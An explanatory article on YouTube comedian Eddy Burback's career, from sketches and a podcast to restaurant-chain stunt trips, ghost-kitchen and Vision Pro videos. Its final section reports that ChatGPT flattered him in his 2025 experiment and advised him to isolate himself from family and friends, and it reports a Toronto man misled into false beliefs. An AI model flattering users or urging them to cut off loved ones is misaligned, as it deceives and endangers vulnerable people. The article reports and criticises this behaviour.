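# Eddy Burback's career: from YouTube comedy to long stunt videos and the 2025 ChatGPT video

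## Sketches, podcasting and commentary, 2011 to 2021

Eddy Burback is an American comedian who makes YouTube videos. His career matters to public discussion of AI because in 2025 he filmed himself following advice from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and so raised the question of how such advice affects a person with a comedy audience. His channel had 2.11 million subscribers in June 2025, according to *Eddy Burback YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), a page from vidIQ, which sells analytics to YouTubers.

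Most of Burback's work is either commentary or stunts. In a commentary video, the host shows existing material, such as an old film, an advert or somebody else's video, and jokes about it. In a stunt video, the host sets a task and films himself carrying it out, as Burback did when he toured every Rainforest Cafe, a chain of jungle-themed restaurants. Writing about him often makes this distinction. Plugged In, which reviews entertainment for families, separates the videos in which he reacts to odd material from those in which he challenges himself to do something. VidCon, a convention for online video makers, uses the terms "commentary" and "performative stunts" in its biography *Eddy Burback*.

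Channels like Burback's earn money from a share of YouTube's advertising revenue, from sponsors who pay for a mention, and from clothes and other merchandise. The adverts alone may not bring in much. For one day in June 2025, vidIQ estimated that 39,040 views had earned Burback between $68 and $203, or roughly $1.70 to $5.20 per thousand views. Its estimate for a month was $2,800 to $8,500. The real figures are private, but even the top of this wide range is modest for a channel of that size, which helps explain why a comedian would want other income.

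By November 2022 Burback owned a clothing brand, Yikes, and had worked with Comedy Central, Funny or Die, SeatGeek and Squarespace, according to Tubefilter's *Pop culture comedian Eddy Burback signs with Odd Projects* (2022), a trade-press notice about his new management company. His VidCon biography says Yikes products consistently sell out, but that is publicity, since the same text contains a line about his "satirical twist" that Tubefilter attributes to the management company. Merchandise mattered more during the coronavirus pandemic, when live events stopped and advert rates were unsteady. A Tubefilter story from that period, filed on the outlet's *eddy burback* page, dealt with counterfeit goods, and Burback made his own video, "People Keep Stealing Our Merch", in May 2020.

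### Two starting dates

The channel dates from June 27, 2011, according to vidIQ. The main account of its next few years is on Fandom, a wiki that fans write and edit. According to the wiki, Burback started the channel as ZADstudios, shared it at first with a friend, and put his own name on it around 2016. Its editors support the old name with links to ZADstudios accounts on Twitter and iFunny, a meme-sharing site. They give no source for the renaming date, so it is a fan's estimate.

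Tubefilter's 2022 notice has him on YouTube "since 2016", five years after his account opened. The later date is roughly when he began the work under his own name. TheTVDB (2020), a volunteer-edited database, dates his earliest video to April 22, 2016. Its yearly lists, excluding specials, total 89 videos by June 2025, and vidIQ counted 86 on the channel that month, so few if any of the channel's videos can date from 2011 to 2015. Burback has probably deleted or hidden his uploads from those years.

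### Sketches and the podcast with Gus Johnson

Burback's early videos were mostly sketches, according to Fandom. His sketch work with Gus Johnson, a Wisconsin comedian whose channel grew quickly in 2017, is better documented. Wentland (2018), in *All Gussied up for Viral Laughs*, a profile of Johnson in a local Wisconsin magazine, wrote that Johnson would start from an everyday annoyance, settle on a general idea and improvise the rest. In one sketch, two men tap their fingers on a table, get carried away, and end by hammering a hole through it. Johnson named Burback, his best friend, as one of his favorite collaborators. There is no record of whether Burback developed his own sketches the same way.

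Their largest scripted project was *Par 9*, a 2017 web series about four friends who manage a run-down golf course in Wisconsin. Johnson created it with Curtis Leszczynski and crowdfunded it on Kickstarter. Gutelle (2017), in *YouTube Comedian Gus Johnson's 'Par 9' Web Series Arrives For Fast-Growing Audience*, found it funny if "a little rough around the edges". Burback played Keith in four episodes, according to IMDb's *Eddy Burback* page, which also lists a credit with Smosh, a long-running YouTube comedy group.

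Gutelle's September 2017 article also mentions that Johnson had just launched a podcast called *Okay, I'll Talk*. Fandom editors list Burback as its co-host from the start and treat *The Gus & Eddy Podcast* as the same show under a later name. Reporting from the time is about equally consistent with a new show and a renamed one. In June 2018, Wentland wrote that the two men would move to Los Angeles that summer, continue as full-time YouTubers, and record a podcast together with guests. The first episode under the new title came out on August 31, 2018, according to TheTVDB's *Gus & Eddy* (2020). The weekly show featured other YouTubers, actors and musicians as guests, and its last episode came out on October 18, 2021.

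For three years it took up a good deal of his working life, at least by number of releases. These are the yearly counts from TheTVDB, without specials:

| Year | Videos on Burback's channel | Episodes of *The Gus & Eddy Podcast* |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9 | – |
| 2017 | 16 | – |
| 2018 | 23 | 13 |
| 2019 | 12 | 44 |
| 2020 | 8 | 43 |
| 2021 | 7 | 35 |

Burback's own videos fell from 23 in 2018 to 7 in 2021, while the podcast came out nearly every week. Volunteers compiled the counts, which contain at least one odd date (the 2018 list begins in January 2017), but the decline is clear enough. When he and Johnson were guests on the *H3 Podcast*, a popular interview show, one of the topics was Burback's "sporadic upload schedule", according to the episode description on TheTVDB. A weekly conversation is quick to make and keeps an audience in touch with its host. That may have made it easier to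 let months go by between videos, though Burback's own reasons may have been different.

Eddy Burback added two smaller outlets near the end of this period, though Fandom is the only source for both. In 2020 he began streaming video games live on Twitch, where he had 106,000 followers by November 2021. In February 2021 he and his twin brother Tony opened a YouTube channel called Burback, where they joke while playing games they remember from childhood. It was his second channel, or his third if the podcast's channel counts. The launch date is at least plausible, since he posted a video called "Twins Make Me Uncomfortable" on his main channel on February 22 of that year, according to TheTVDB.

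### "Stranger Danger" and the commentary method

Burback made sketches first and commentary later, according to Fandom, but there is no firm date for the change. By 2019, people were coming to his channel for the commentary, and "Stranger Danger Films from the 90's are Insane" attracted the most.

"Stranger danger" is a slogan for teaching children to be wary of adults they do not know, and the films in the title are safety lessons on that theme. Kennedy Unthank, who reviewed the channel for Plugged In, grouped them with the old sex-education films that Burback has also covered, because both were made with good intentions and some have aged badly. The comedy comes from watching an earnest children's film as an adult, decades later, and pointing out things the child was never supposed to notice. Viewers of about Burback's age may also remember such films from school, and VidCon promotes his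 "relatable 90s and 00s nostalgia" in its biography of him.

Commentary videos are also cheap to make. *Par 9* needed a cast, a golf course and a fundraising campaign, while a commentary video needs only some old footage and one person with a camera and something to say. The format's weakness is that its targets cannot answer back, and the people in an amateurish film are easy to laugh at. Unthank thought Burback's jokes and criticisms often had merit but could be "pretty mean-spirited".

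The video passed one million views, and Burback's subscriber count roughly doubled over 2019, according to the Shorty Awards' *Eddy Burback* page, which attributes much of the growth to videos like this one. The page is written to praise him and gives no subscriber totals. Burback was a finalist for YouTube Comedian in the 12th Shorty Awards, which honored work on social media, in 2020. The Shorty Awards' *YouTube Comedian of the Year* page says the category includes comedians who use characters, perform skits or "simply talk into their camera", so both his old and new styles qualified. Fandom lists him at one million subscribers on May 10, 2022, so the channel probably had fewer than that at the end of 2021.

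He kept using the formula after 2019. His 2020 videos listed on TheTVDB include "Commercials That Still Haunt My Dreams" in May, "Spy High: The Most 2000's Movie of All Time" in October and "Timmy the Tooth Haunts My Dreams" in December. "Anti-Smoking Campaigns on Tik Tok", from November, applied the approach of the "Stranger Danger" video to newer messages also meant to help young people.

Other videos from the same two years had powerful targets. "Remember When Microsoft Lied to Us?" came out in February 2020, and "Jeff Bezos is a Cartoon Villain" and "Bill Maher Needs to Stop Talking" in August and October 2021. Titles are weak evidence of what a video contains, but Unthank's review describes a couple of Burback's videos on the flaws of late-night television as well researched. "Did Late Night TV Change in 2020?", from August 2020, is presumably one of them. Unthank also credits him with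 drawing attention to creators who upload disgusting and inappropriate videos to YouTube Kids, the site's section for children. In videos like these, Burback made an argument about a company or an industry and added jokes to it.

One video from this period comes close to a stunt. In "I Built the Perfect Streaming Service", from October 2020, Burback invented a service called Netfulu, which Tubefilter later described as "unholy". The subject was still popular culture, but he made something for the video instead of only showing other people's work.

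His videos were still fairly short. TheTVDB lists the last three of 2021, on Bezos, Maher and the television series *Glee*, at 15, 18 and 21 minutes. By June 2025, the average length of all the videos on his channel was about 34.5 minutes, according to vidIQ.

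## Eating at every Rainforest Cafe and every Margaritaville, 2022 and 2023

In 2022 Burback watched *Morbius* five times at a cinema. Internet users were already joking that nobody had seen the film, which is about a Marvel character known as the "living vampire", and had made up the catchphrase "it's Morbin time". Its release date had moved six times, critics disliked it and few people went, according to BuzzFeed News' *We Might Have Successfully Memed “Morbius” Back Into Theaters*. Two months after the premiere, more than 1,000 cinemas showed it again for a weekend in June, and BuzzFeed News thought the jokes might be the reason.

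Tubefilter described Burback's stunt briefly, saying that he saw the film "in real life" five times. A commentary host would have needed to see it only once. The other four viewings could hardly have taught Burback anything about the film, and the wasted time is the joke. The film is the same each time, so any story has to come from how the repetition affects him. His restaurant films work the same way, but they give viewers much more to look at.

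### Eighteen Rainforest Cafes in three weeks

Burback released "I ate at every Rainforest Cafe in the Country" in the summer of 2022. Rainforest Cafes serve burgers, pasta and seafood among fake plants and animatronic animals, with occasional simulated thunderstorms. The chain opened its first restaurant in a Minnesota mall in 1994 and grew to 45 locations that decade before it began to shrink, according to The Takeout's *Only 16 Of These Nostalgic Kitschy Restaurants Remain In The US*.

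Burback and his travelling partner, Ted Nivison, explained in their videos that they chose Rainforest Cafe because so many of its restaurants were closing, as Morrelli recalled in *The weight of the rainforest rests on my shoulders*, an essay for the student radio station at George Washington University. Burback tells his viewers that they probably know the chain from a mall near their hometown, and that the restaurant there has probably closed. In the Chicago area, where he comes from, the Schaumburg and downtown restaurants had closed in 2020, which left only the one at Gurnee Mills.

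Nivison was another comic YouTuber. The Create Unknown's podcast episode *Ted Nivison* (2021) billed him as a "pioneering food explorer" and mentioned his new podcast, *Chuckle Sandwich*. The trip put Burback on camera with a different partner after his podcast with Gus Johnson ended in October 2021.

Their rule was to eat at every Rainforest Cafe in North America, including one in Canada, although Burback's title used the word "Country". Stangland reported in *A YouTube gem goes to Gurnee and beyond*, a short piece in a suburban Chicago newspaper, that they drove to all 18 in three weeks and that Burback cut the footage to 36 minutes. The longest of his last three videos of 2021 was 21 minutes.

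A rule like this gives the film much of its structure. The audience knows from the start how the film will end and can count down to it, and the travellers can't skip a restaurant because it is far away or bad. In the introduction, Burback calls this "quite possibly the stupidest idea for a trip" he has ever heard, then agrees to go.

The plot comes from how Burback changes over the three weeks, since eighteen meals in very similar rooms would make a dull film if each one got the same treatment. Stangland picked out the moment when he cracks. At Gurnee, the 16th stop, Burback eats a plate of Korean spicy stir-fry, goes to the bathroom and stares at a painting of a tiger and other animals on the wall. "They're watching me and laughing at me," he says. The painting is ordinary decoration for the chain, and the joke is that he has now seen so much of it that he takes the animals for an audience.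 Under the rule, he still has to visit two more restaurants, just when he most wants to stop.

It is hard to judge how much of this is acting. Burback started out making sketches, and he chose which parts of three weeks of travel to show. The stir-fry and the tiredness were presumably real, but the speech about the tiger is at least partly a performance.

Other scenes depend on the differences between the restaurants. About three quarters of the way through, the pair reach Edison, New Jersey, which Burback calls "the saddest Rainforest Cafe I've ever seen". He says employees at other branches had told them it was the worst, and he points to its sign and the mall around it. Morrelli, who grew up twelve minutes away, held her breath as the two men got closer to it on screen. She knew it was bad, because it had got rid of the tropical fish it could not afford and left the empty tanks in the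 dining room. But she had spent some of her childhood there, and Burback's verdict stung. It also gave her an excuse to go back, supposedly as a joke, until the restaurant closed in February 2025.

Her essay shows the film's nostalgic side, which a summary of the stunt can miss. Burback's 1990s safety films had amused people who half remembered such films from school. Rainforest Cafe appeals in a similar way to people who went there as children, though they can still go back, or could until recently.

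The film found a large audience. Burback's video had over 9.3 million views and Nivison's 7.2 million, according to Wolf Tracks, the student newspaper of Newsome High School in Florida. The article is undated, but its figures are probably from around 2024. It gives the number of Rainforest Cafes worldwide as 23, as does Lee (2024) in *Rainforest Cafe*, written for a student paper at Texas A&M University at Galveston. Burback's whole channel had about 173.8 million views in June 2025, according to vidIQ, or roughly two million per video.

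Other people soon made all or part of the trip. On August 13, 2022, *Food Theory*, a YouTube series about food, released an episode in which the host visits the Rainforest Cafe in Paris and looks for a hidden story in its decor. The host credits Burback and Nivison with the idea in the episode description, which appears on TheTVDB's page *I Went To Rainforest Cafe For The LORE!* (2022). Lee, a student at a university four miles from the Galveston restaurant, wrote that Nivison had made that branch popular by naming it the best, but this is a local impression without visitor numbers to support it. Even if the videos did bring in customers, the chain still shrank. The Takeout later counted 17 restaurants in North America, one fewer than at the time of the trip.

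### The same trip on Nivison's channel

Nivison's film, "I Drove to Every Rainforest Cafe in North America", runs 30 minutes. He and Burback visited the same restaurants on the same days, so their videos differ because of what each man noticed, filmed and kept. In *Margariforest Cafeville* (2023), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter about both years' videos, hippybear wrote that doing one trip with different approaches and editing can produce "very different narratives".

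Burback's version focuses more on his own state of mind. Sandlin (2023), in *Man eats at all 22 Margaritaville restaurants in the U.S. and Canada*, an article for the website Boing Boing, preferred Burback's film of the second trip because he "expresses a lot more existential angst". She was writing about the 2023 trip, but the tiger scene suggests that the same was true of the 2022 one. One person in the MetaFilter thread was pleased to see both men there but was "more of a Ted fan".

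Making two films also makes practical sense. Petrol for a three-week drive costs about the same whether one or both men publish a video about it, and viewers who enjoy one version have a reason to visit the other man's channel. Neither man is on record as saying this was why they made two.

### Twenty-two Margaritavilles in 24 days

A year later they did the same with Margaritaville, a chain of restaurants, resorts and casinos named after a Jimmy Buffett song. The first restaurant opened in Key West, Florida, in 1985, and by 2023 there were 21 in the United States and one in Niagara Falls, Canada, according to *Two Guys Ate At Every Single Margaritaville In America*, Toole's article for the men's lifestyle site BroBible. The new videos were online by July 21, 2023, when hippybear posted all four.

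| | Rainforest Cafe, 2022 | Margaritaville, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 18 | 22 |
| Length of trip | three weeks | 24 days |
| Burback's video | 36 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Nivison's video | 30 minutes | 46 minutes |
| Burback's low point | 16th restaurant | after the 18th or 19th |

The Margaritaville trip followed the same rule, with the same partner, and again led to a pair of videos. In both films, Burback's morale collapses after more than four fifths of the meals. Sandlin dates this to the 18th or 19th Margaritaville, when Burback's stomach aches and he loses faith in the project. Toole noticed a dip in Pigeon Forge, Tennessee, after a livelier stretch in Florida. Burback got through it by asking himself what Jimmy would do.

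Burback's Margaritaville video is about 60 percent longer than his Rainforest Cafe video, though it covers only 22 percent more restaurants. Some of the extra time is spent on things other than eating. The two men started at the Margaritaville at Universal CityWalk in Hollywood and finished on the Las Vegas Strip. On the way, they stayed at several Margaritaville hotels and stopped at a Buc-cee's, part of a chain of enormous petrol stations, and at The Thing, a roadside attraction in Arizona.

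The bigger change was in the story. The first trip's story was a joke about a declining chain and the gradual toll on Burback's body, while the second's centered on Buffett. Every restaurant plays the singer's music and interviews on its televisions. As Sandlin describes it, Burback comes to appreciate the Margaritaville way of life, falls in love with Buffett, and then sours on it all. This makes his disillusionment greater than a run of bad meals would. The film also explores the conflict between the relaxation Margaritaville sells and the strain of eating there 22 times in 24 days.

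The restaurants were also less alike than Sandlin expected. Their signs have similar lettering, and most of the restaurants sell a "Cheeseburger in Paradise", but many dishes differ and so does the quality. The Canadian branch serves "Buffalo poutine". As Toole reads the pair's verdicts, Tulsa had the best food, Syracuse was the most disappointing, and the staff in Atlanta earned special praise. Toole also mentions stomach trouble and occasional murderous thoughts. The film could serve as a rough guide to the chain, but the men visited each restaurant only once and were increasingly sick of the menu. Sandlin enjoyed the film but still didn't want to eat at a Margaritaville.

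The sharpest criticism in the MetaFilter thread came from solotoro, a user who had lived between some of the restaurants. Solotoro liked the videos but wondered whether the two men, who mispronounce Biloxi, Mississippi, had talked to anybody while they stayed there. The mistake is small, but it shows a real limit of the format, because travellers who have to reach a restaurant nearly every day don't see much of the towns. Another user asked why anyone would do this to themselves and jokingly proposed that the government nationalize YouTube and delete the videos.

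A third user remembered a man named Winter who had already set out to visit every Starbucks. Starbucks has far too many branches for a film like Burback's, which needs a chain small enough to finish and strange enough to be worth filming. A user called tiny frying pan doubted that another such chain was left. Someone suggested the Cheesecake Factory, which had 211 restaurants in the United States. Visiting them all at the pace of the Margaritaville trip would take about seven and a half months.

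Plugged In groups the two trips with a video in which Burback tries to bowl two perfect games in a row. The bowling attempt depended on skill and could easily fail, but finishing the restaurant trips mostly took time, money and a strong stomach, so the comedy had to come from what he went through to finish them.

### Subscribers, management and merchandise

Fandom lists Burback's channel as reaching a million subscribers in May 2022, before the Rainforest Cafe film came out, so those subscribers cannot have come from the film. The channel had passed two million by June 2025, after both trips, his investigation of delivery-only restaurants and several other videos. The totals do not show how many new subscribers each video brought in.

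Burback signed with Odd Projects, a talent management company, in November 2022, between the two trips. Its founder, Nate Ruff, was to manage him personally, with help from Grant Sharretts, a talent coordinator. Tubefilter reported that they planned to start with digital platforms, merchandise, licensing and endorsements. Ruff praised Burback's "already impressive" career without singling out the restaurant film. Tubefilter's summary of his work listed the Rainforest Cafe trip and *Morbius* alongside his jokes about bad Shark Week programmes and Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse.

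He already sold merchandise through Yikes and had several brand partnerships. Odd Projects was taking on an existing business and hoped to enlarge it.

Long trips gave him more reason to want income from sponsors and clothing sales. At the advertising rates that vidIQ estimated for his channel in June 2025, 9.3 million views would be worth very roughly $16,000 to $48,000, spread over years. That money would have to cover three weeks of restaurants, hotels and driving, and then the editing. The real figure could be well outside this range, because advert rates change and longer videos can carry more adverts. A film like this is a much bigger financial risk than a commentary video made at home, and a sponsor or a clothing sale can cover some of that risk.

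Burback kept his earlier reputation for commentary after the trips. For its June 2024 convention, VidCon described him as best known for commentary and put him on a panel called "The Commentary Chronicles".

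## Testing delivery apps and the Apple Vision Pro, 2023 and 2024

Between his two films about restaurant chains, Burback made "The Deceptive World of Ghost Kitchens", a 40-minute video about restaurants that have no dining room. It came out on March 6, 2023, and had 6.9 million views within four months, according to *Ghost Kitchens*, an entry in the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme. Ghost kitchens cook for delivery, and sometimes for pickup, often under many restaurant names at once. The first post in *Where does your food actually come from?* (2023), a MetaFilter thread opened on the release day, describes the video as starting like one of his normal food stunts and then veering "dangerously close to actual journalism".

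The first ghost kitchen in the United States opened in New York in 2013, according to *The Problem With the Ghost Kitchen Business Model* (Gabel, 2023). Its owner sold sandwiches as Butcher Block and salads as Leafage. The idea spread in 2020, when the pandemic closed dining rooms and more people ordered in. The Markup (2020), a technology news site, warned that a virtual restaurant on a delivery app can look exactly like a local pizza shop. Pizza that seemed to come from a family business might really come from Chuck E. Cheese, a national chain.

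Other chains did the same. Chili's staff cook the food for It's Just Wings, which has no dining room of its own. Denny's ran Burger Den and Melt Down alongside its diners. The owner needs no extra furniture or waiters and can cheaply try out a new name, menu or price.

### Nine fish sandwiches

Burback began his test on an ordering app, where he found a fish sandwich on the menus of nine restaurants with different names. All nine charged the same price, and some used the same photograph. He ordered one from each and collected them himself. They all came from one kitchen, in identical packaging. One MetaFilter user recalled that the staff handed them over together in a couple of bags and didn't pretend they came from different places. Burback took a bite of each and could not tell them apart. Gabel reported that the kitchen was trading as 44 restaurants on the app.

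Collecting the food was a good decision because it showed viewers much more than having nine couriers deliver it would have. A user in the thread guessed that Burback wanted to avoid delivery fees, since he was already spending hundreds of dollars on food, and to show where the orders came from.

The sameness of the meals at Rainforest Cafe was a problem that Burback had to turn into comedy, but he used the sandwiches to show that they were the same. He needed more than two because a single match might have been a coincidence.

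The shared counter and the matching bags are the strongest evidence. The tasting is weaker evidence because Burback already knew where the sandwiches came from, and fried fish from two unrelated takeaways might taste similar. The test also doesn't show who owned the nine listings Burback ordered from. Gabel thought one parent company probably owned many of the 44, but separate businesses can also share a kitchen. The other 35 listings could have been more copies, or restaurants with their own food.

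Generalizing from this kitchen to the whole industry is even harder. The industry includes more than 7,000 businesses in the United States, according to Smrstik's *Cooking in the Dark*, an article on a law school's blog. Burback presumably chose his kitchen because the listings looked suspicious, which makes for a better video than a random choice but shows little about how common the practice is.

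Student newspapers covered other cases. The Urban Legend reported that Virtual Dining Concepts, a company that creates delivery brands, offered the same fish sandwich at the same price under 19 names in Long Beach, California. GH Falcon's *The invisible kitchens* describes 22 restaurants at one address in Hollywood.

Better evidence came on March 27, three weeks after the video's release, when a MetaFilter user posted a Wall Street Journal headline saying that Uber Eats would take down thousands of virtual brands. The company planned to stop restaurants from listing several brands with the same menu, so there were enough duplicates for one of the largest delivery apps to treat them as clutter. Uber Eats had probably been preparing a change that large before Burback's video came out, and there is no evidence that he caused it.

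### Is it just competition?

Some viewers saw no scandal in the video. A MetaFilter user called 2N2222 argued that opening a virtual restaurant is no more anti-competitive than opening a real one, and compared the complaints to those restaurant owners once made about food trucks. 2N2222 added that restaurant owners weren't the ones complaining this time, and that some of them might be running ghost kitchens themselves. But 2N2222 also thought the business model was flawed, because a kitchen with many names competes with itself. Another user suggested that central cooking might improve the food.

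The replies mostly accepted that restaurants may share a kitchen but objected to duplicate listings. qxntpqbbbqxl pointed out that a ghost kitchen could have ten entries for one menu while the family restaurant down the street had only one. The user compared this to a Sybil attack, in which someone creates many false identities on a computer network to gain influence over its reputation system. LizBoBiz imagined a billboard with 20 restaurant adverts, 19 of them for the same place under different names.

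These replies are more convincing. Opening a second real restaurant means paying rent and wages, which limits how many anyone will open, while adding a second listing costs very little. If a customer looking for a fish sandwich saw ten listings, nine from one kitchen and one from an independent restaurant, and chose at random, the kitchen would get the order nine times out of ten without having better or cheaper food. Real customers look at ratings and prices, so the true advantage is smaller. But Gabel describes two ways it can grow. Orders lead the app to recommend a brand more often, and an owner can delete a brand with bad reviews and relaunch it under a new name.

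The point about a kitchen competing with itself is partly right. Nine listings would bring in no extra money if they only divided the kitchen's existing customers. They bring in extra money if they take orders from other restaurants, which is the harm the critics describe. Neither side in the thread had sales figures, so the size of the harm is unknown. The Uber Eats policy made much the same distinction as the replies, since it applied to brands with the same menu and not to other virtual restaurants.

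Ghost kitchens can also help small businesses. Cascadia Daily News, a local outlet in Washington State, looked for ghost kitchens in Bellingham and wrote that at best they help independent restaurants stay in business. A MetaFilter user in Chicago remembered a shared kitchen that opened around the start of the pandemic with several small delivery-only restaurants. The user liked the arrangement because dining rooms are expensive to run, but as far as the user knew, only chains were left there by 2023.

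### MrBeast Burger and food safety

Burback also reviewed MrBeast Burger, a delivery-only brand named after one of the most popular people on YouTube. According to *What is a Ghost Kitchen?* (2023), an article on the retail trade site RetailWire, he included part of an interview in which MrBeast said the original idea was to help restaurants earn money during lockdown.

On July 31, 2023, nearly five months after Burback's video, MrBeast sued Virtual Dining Concepts, the company behind the burger. GH Falcon reported his claims that the company had put expansion ahead of quality and that more than half of the restaurants had ratings below two stars out of five. The company called the suit meritless and countersued, saying that he had broken their contract and damaged the brand himself. The dispute was about bad food, so it doesn't confirm Burback's argument about duplicate listings. If MrBeast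 was right, though, he had little control over the kitchens that made the burger sold under his name.

The video's other serious subject was safety. One viewer wondered afterward whether anyone inspects these kitchens. RetailWire reported that health inspectors have trouble keeping track of them, and that some restaurants that had closed over safety violations reopened as ghost kitchens, but it named no restaurants and gave no figures. The nine sandwiches are not evidence for any of this, so the safety argument needs other support.

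Plugged In credited Burback with describing "genuine problems" and counted the video among his more popular ones, but noted that most of his work is meant to make people laugh. The ghost kitchen industry later shrank. In The Week's *Ghost kitchens are pulling a disappearing act*, a restaurant specialist at the consulting firm Deloitte says the impact of ghost kitchens "was overestimated". That gives some support to 2N2222's doubts about the business model, though it doesn't make up for any orders restaurants lost to the duplicates in the meantime.

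Burback did not give up endurance for investigation after this. The Margaritaville film came out four months later.

### "Apple's $3500 Nightmare"

In 2024 he turned to the Apple Vision Pro, a headset that shows films and apps over a live video view of the room. Apple released it on February 2 of that year for $3,500. The company had spent eight years developing it, compared with three for the iPhone, and did not try to keep expectations low, according to Ball's *9 Takeaways from the Vision Pro After 6 Months*.

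The headset was an expensive prop even for a successful YouTuber. At the advertising rates vidIQ estimated for Burback's channel in 2025, a video would need roughly 670,000 to 2.1 million views to earn back its price.

Burback did not recommend the Vision Pro. Viewers who discussed "Apple's $3500 Nightmare" online described the video as unusually serious, though lightened by jokes, and as much about the modern internet as about the headset. One was surprised to feel so contemplative after laughing so much. Another thought Burback made his case very effectively but wished he would read his script faster.

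Other YouTubers also had mixed feelings about the device. According to Vice, Casey Neistat called it the "single greatest piece of tech I've ever used". A YouTuber named Tomasso, who went viral for wearing one while eating out, felt it put a strange barrier between him and other people, and called his video "the sad reality of apple vision pro". He shared some of Burback's gloom, which was therefore not just a comedian's exaggeration.

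Viewers' main complaint was that Burback had passed over the headset's uses for work. It can show a large virtual monitor for a Mac, which would suit people who travel or have no desk of their own. One defender of the headset compared it to noise-cancelling headphones for the eyes, because the wearer can fade out a busy office. These viewers also noted that Burback couldn't use the features that link the headset to a Mac. That is a real gap in the test, since anyone who wants the headset as a monitor would learn little from it.

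It is less clear whether those features would have changed his verdict. At launch, the headset could show only one Mac screen at a time, while some MacBooks can run three ordinary monitors. A viewer who managed a large organization asked what would justify doubling the cost of each employee's equipment, and most of the answers were about particular kinds of workers. Even the headset's defenders called it a niche product and agreed that most buyers didn't need it.

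Reviewers who used the Vision Pro for work had mixed results. Zitron says in *The Apple Vision Pro* that he wrote most of a newsletter in the headset, but he needed a Bluetooth keyboard. He also spent 15 minutes and two restarts trying to rename a document, because the headset kept misreading where he was looking. Brad Lynch had a much better experience. Voices of VR's *Apple Vision Pro as Screen Replacement Power User Brad Lynch on Overlays* presents him as an enthusiast who found the picture good enough to replace ordinary screens. But he scrapped his formal review, partly because his audience of virtual-reality gamers was less interested in that use, and Burback's comedy audience was probably even less interested.

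Apple had also marketed the headset for use at home. NZ Herald described an advert in which a father sits alone on a couch and watches a 3D video of his children playing. The columnist found an "eerie solitude" in it. Given that advert, it was fair to test the headset in ordinary life and to ask whether it makes ordinary life lonelier.

A test of home use can still fail to show what the headset does well. Stratechery's *The Apple Vision Pro* describes the headset as better than an iPad in nearly every way as a personal video player. Someone who mostly wants to watch films alone and can afford it might reasonably ignore Burback's advice.

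One viewer also suspected that Burback had set up his FaceTime avatar wrongly. Apple calls these avatars personas, and they replace the wearer's face on video calls. The model in Apple's demonstration had her hair pulled back for the scan. Burback may well have made a mistake, but a strange-looking persona doesn't prove it. In MacRumors' *Apple Vision Pro Reviewers Say Persona Feature is 'Deeply Weird'* (2024), the technology writer John Gruber says his own hair came out like "a shiny plastic Lego hairpiece". Apple labeled the feature a beta, meaning it was unfinished.

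A different objection came from a viewer who usually likes Burback's work but thought he had run several unrelated problems together and made too much of not knowing what to do with the headset. That criticism is sound for somebody deciding whether to buy one, because a tiresome website is just as tiresome on a phone. It matters less if the video is an essay about how much of life people already spend looking at screens, since a screen worn on the face is an obvious place to start. His boredom is harder to assess. He had found a serious fault in a $3,500 computer if most buyers would also run out of things to do, but otherwise he had mainly learned something about himself.

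Both videos start with one customer using a product in an ordinary way and lead to an argument about the companies that sell it. Burback had criticized companies before, in commentary videos about Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, but here he used the product himself and made his experience part of the argument, as he would again with ChatGPT in 2025. The ghost-kitchen argument is stronger because it depends less on him. Anyone with the app could have ordered the same nine sandwiches and received the same bags, but a frequent traveler with a MacBook could wear the headset for as long as Burback did and decide to keep it.

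## Following ChatGPT's advice: the 2025 video

Burback also tried living without a smartphone for 30 days. He locked his iPhone and Apple Watch in a safe, bought a corded landline with an answering machine, and wrote out bus routes on paper. The 46-minute video had more than 4.3 million views by October 31, 2025, according to Good Good Good's *More and more people are opting for 'dumb phones'*. Burback said the month greatly helped his mental health, although spam callers kept ringing the landline and he felt less safe travelling at night without a phone. Friends and family filled the answering machine with loving messages.

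In autumn 2025 Burback released "ChatGPT made me delusional", a video about an hour long. In it, he tells ChatGPT something ridiculous about himself, follows its advice and films what happens. That advice includes cutting people off. ChatGPT also chose his destinations, whereas he had known every stop on his Rainforest Cafe trip before he set out.

Burback did not become delusional. In *LLMs, Creativity, and Experience*, a 2026 essay for a newsletter critical of AI, Ward calls the video's title clickbait because the video was a "knowing experiment". Burback wanted to understand what happens to people who do believe their chatbot, according to *ChatGPT Plays Along With YouTuber’s Delusions, Things Turn Dark Fast* (Miller, 2025), a short article on an Australian news site.

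### Sycophancy and AI psychosis

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It comes partly from how companies train chatbots. After a model has learned to predict text, people compare pairs of its answers and pick the ones they like better, and the company adjusts the model to give more answers like those. Ward points out that people don't always like what is good for them, and cites a March 2026 paper on how chatbots respond to accounts of personal conflicts. The chatbots were far more sycophantic than human advisers, even when the user had done something harmful or illegal. Users preferred and trusted the sycophantic answers, so a company that trains only on such preferences will get more flattery.

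AI psychosis is a popular label for delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. It is not a diagnosis, and some people now use it much more loosely. Ward mentions a guest on a programming podcast who applied it to his own excitement and agitation about AI coding tools. Burback's video is about AI psychosis in the narrower sense.

### The smartest baby of 1996

Burback began by claiming, "I was the smartest baby in the world in the year 1996", as quoted by Boing Boing. According to Miller, he said he had produced masterpieces and solved complex equations before his first birthday. He expected ChatGPT to push back, but it agreed enthusiastically within two messages.

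The claim suits both a comedy and a test because viewers need no expertise to see that it is false. Real delusions can be much harder to check. Michigan Public (2026) reported that ChatGPT had convinced Allan Brooks, a Toronto man, that he had discovered serious cybersecurity threats, which an ordinary person can't easily rule out. Brooks warned government authorities in two countries.

Reviewers disagree about whether Burback or ChatGPT escalated the story. Miller says Burback deliberately fed ChatGPT increasingly absurd claims. Boing Boing says ChatGPT built everything else from one comic belief. Ward says ChatGPT led Burback to the idea of being the smartest baby, which is hard to reconcile with the other two accounts. *ChatGPT made me delusional* (Walker, 2025), a short blog post by a viewer, describes ChatGPT repeatedly suggesting things that could be true but almost certainly weren't.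 Burback most likely supplied the belief and some of the later prompts, while ChatGPT supplied many of the plans. This affects how alarming the video is, because ChatGPT would have been inventing next steps as well as agreeing with him.

Miller reports that ChatGPT advised Burback to go to the desert, cut off contact with his family and friends, and stop sharing his location with his twin brother. Burback had hinted that his loved ones did not understand his genius, and ChatGPT encouraged him to withdraw from them rather than talk to them. Walker also thought ChatGPT was always ready to suggest that the people closest to Burback might be his problem.

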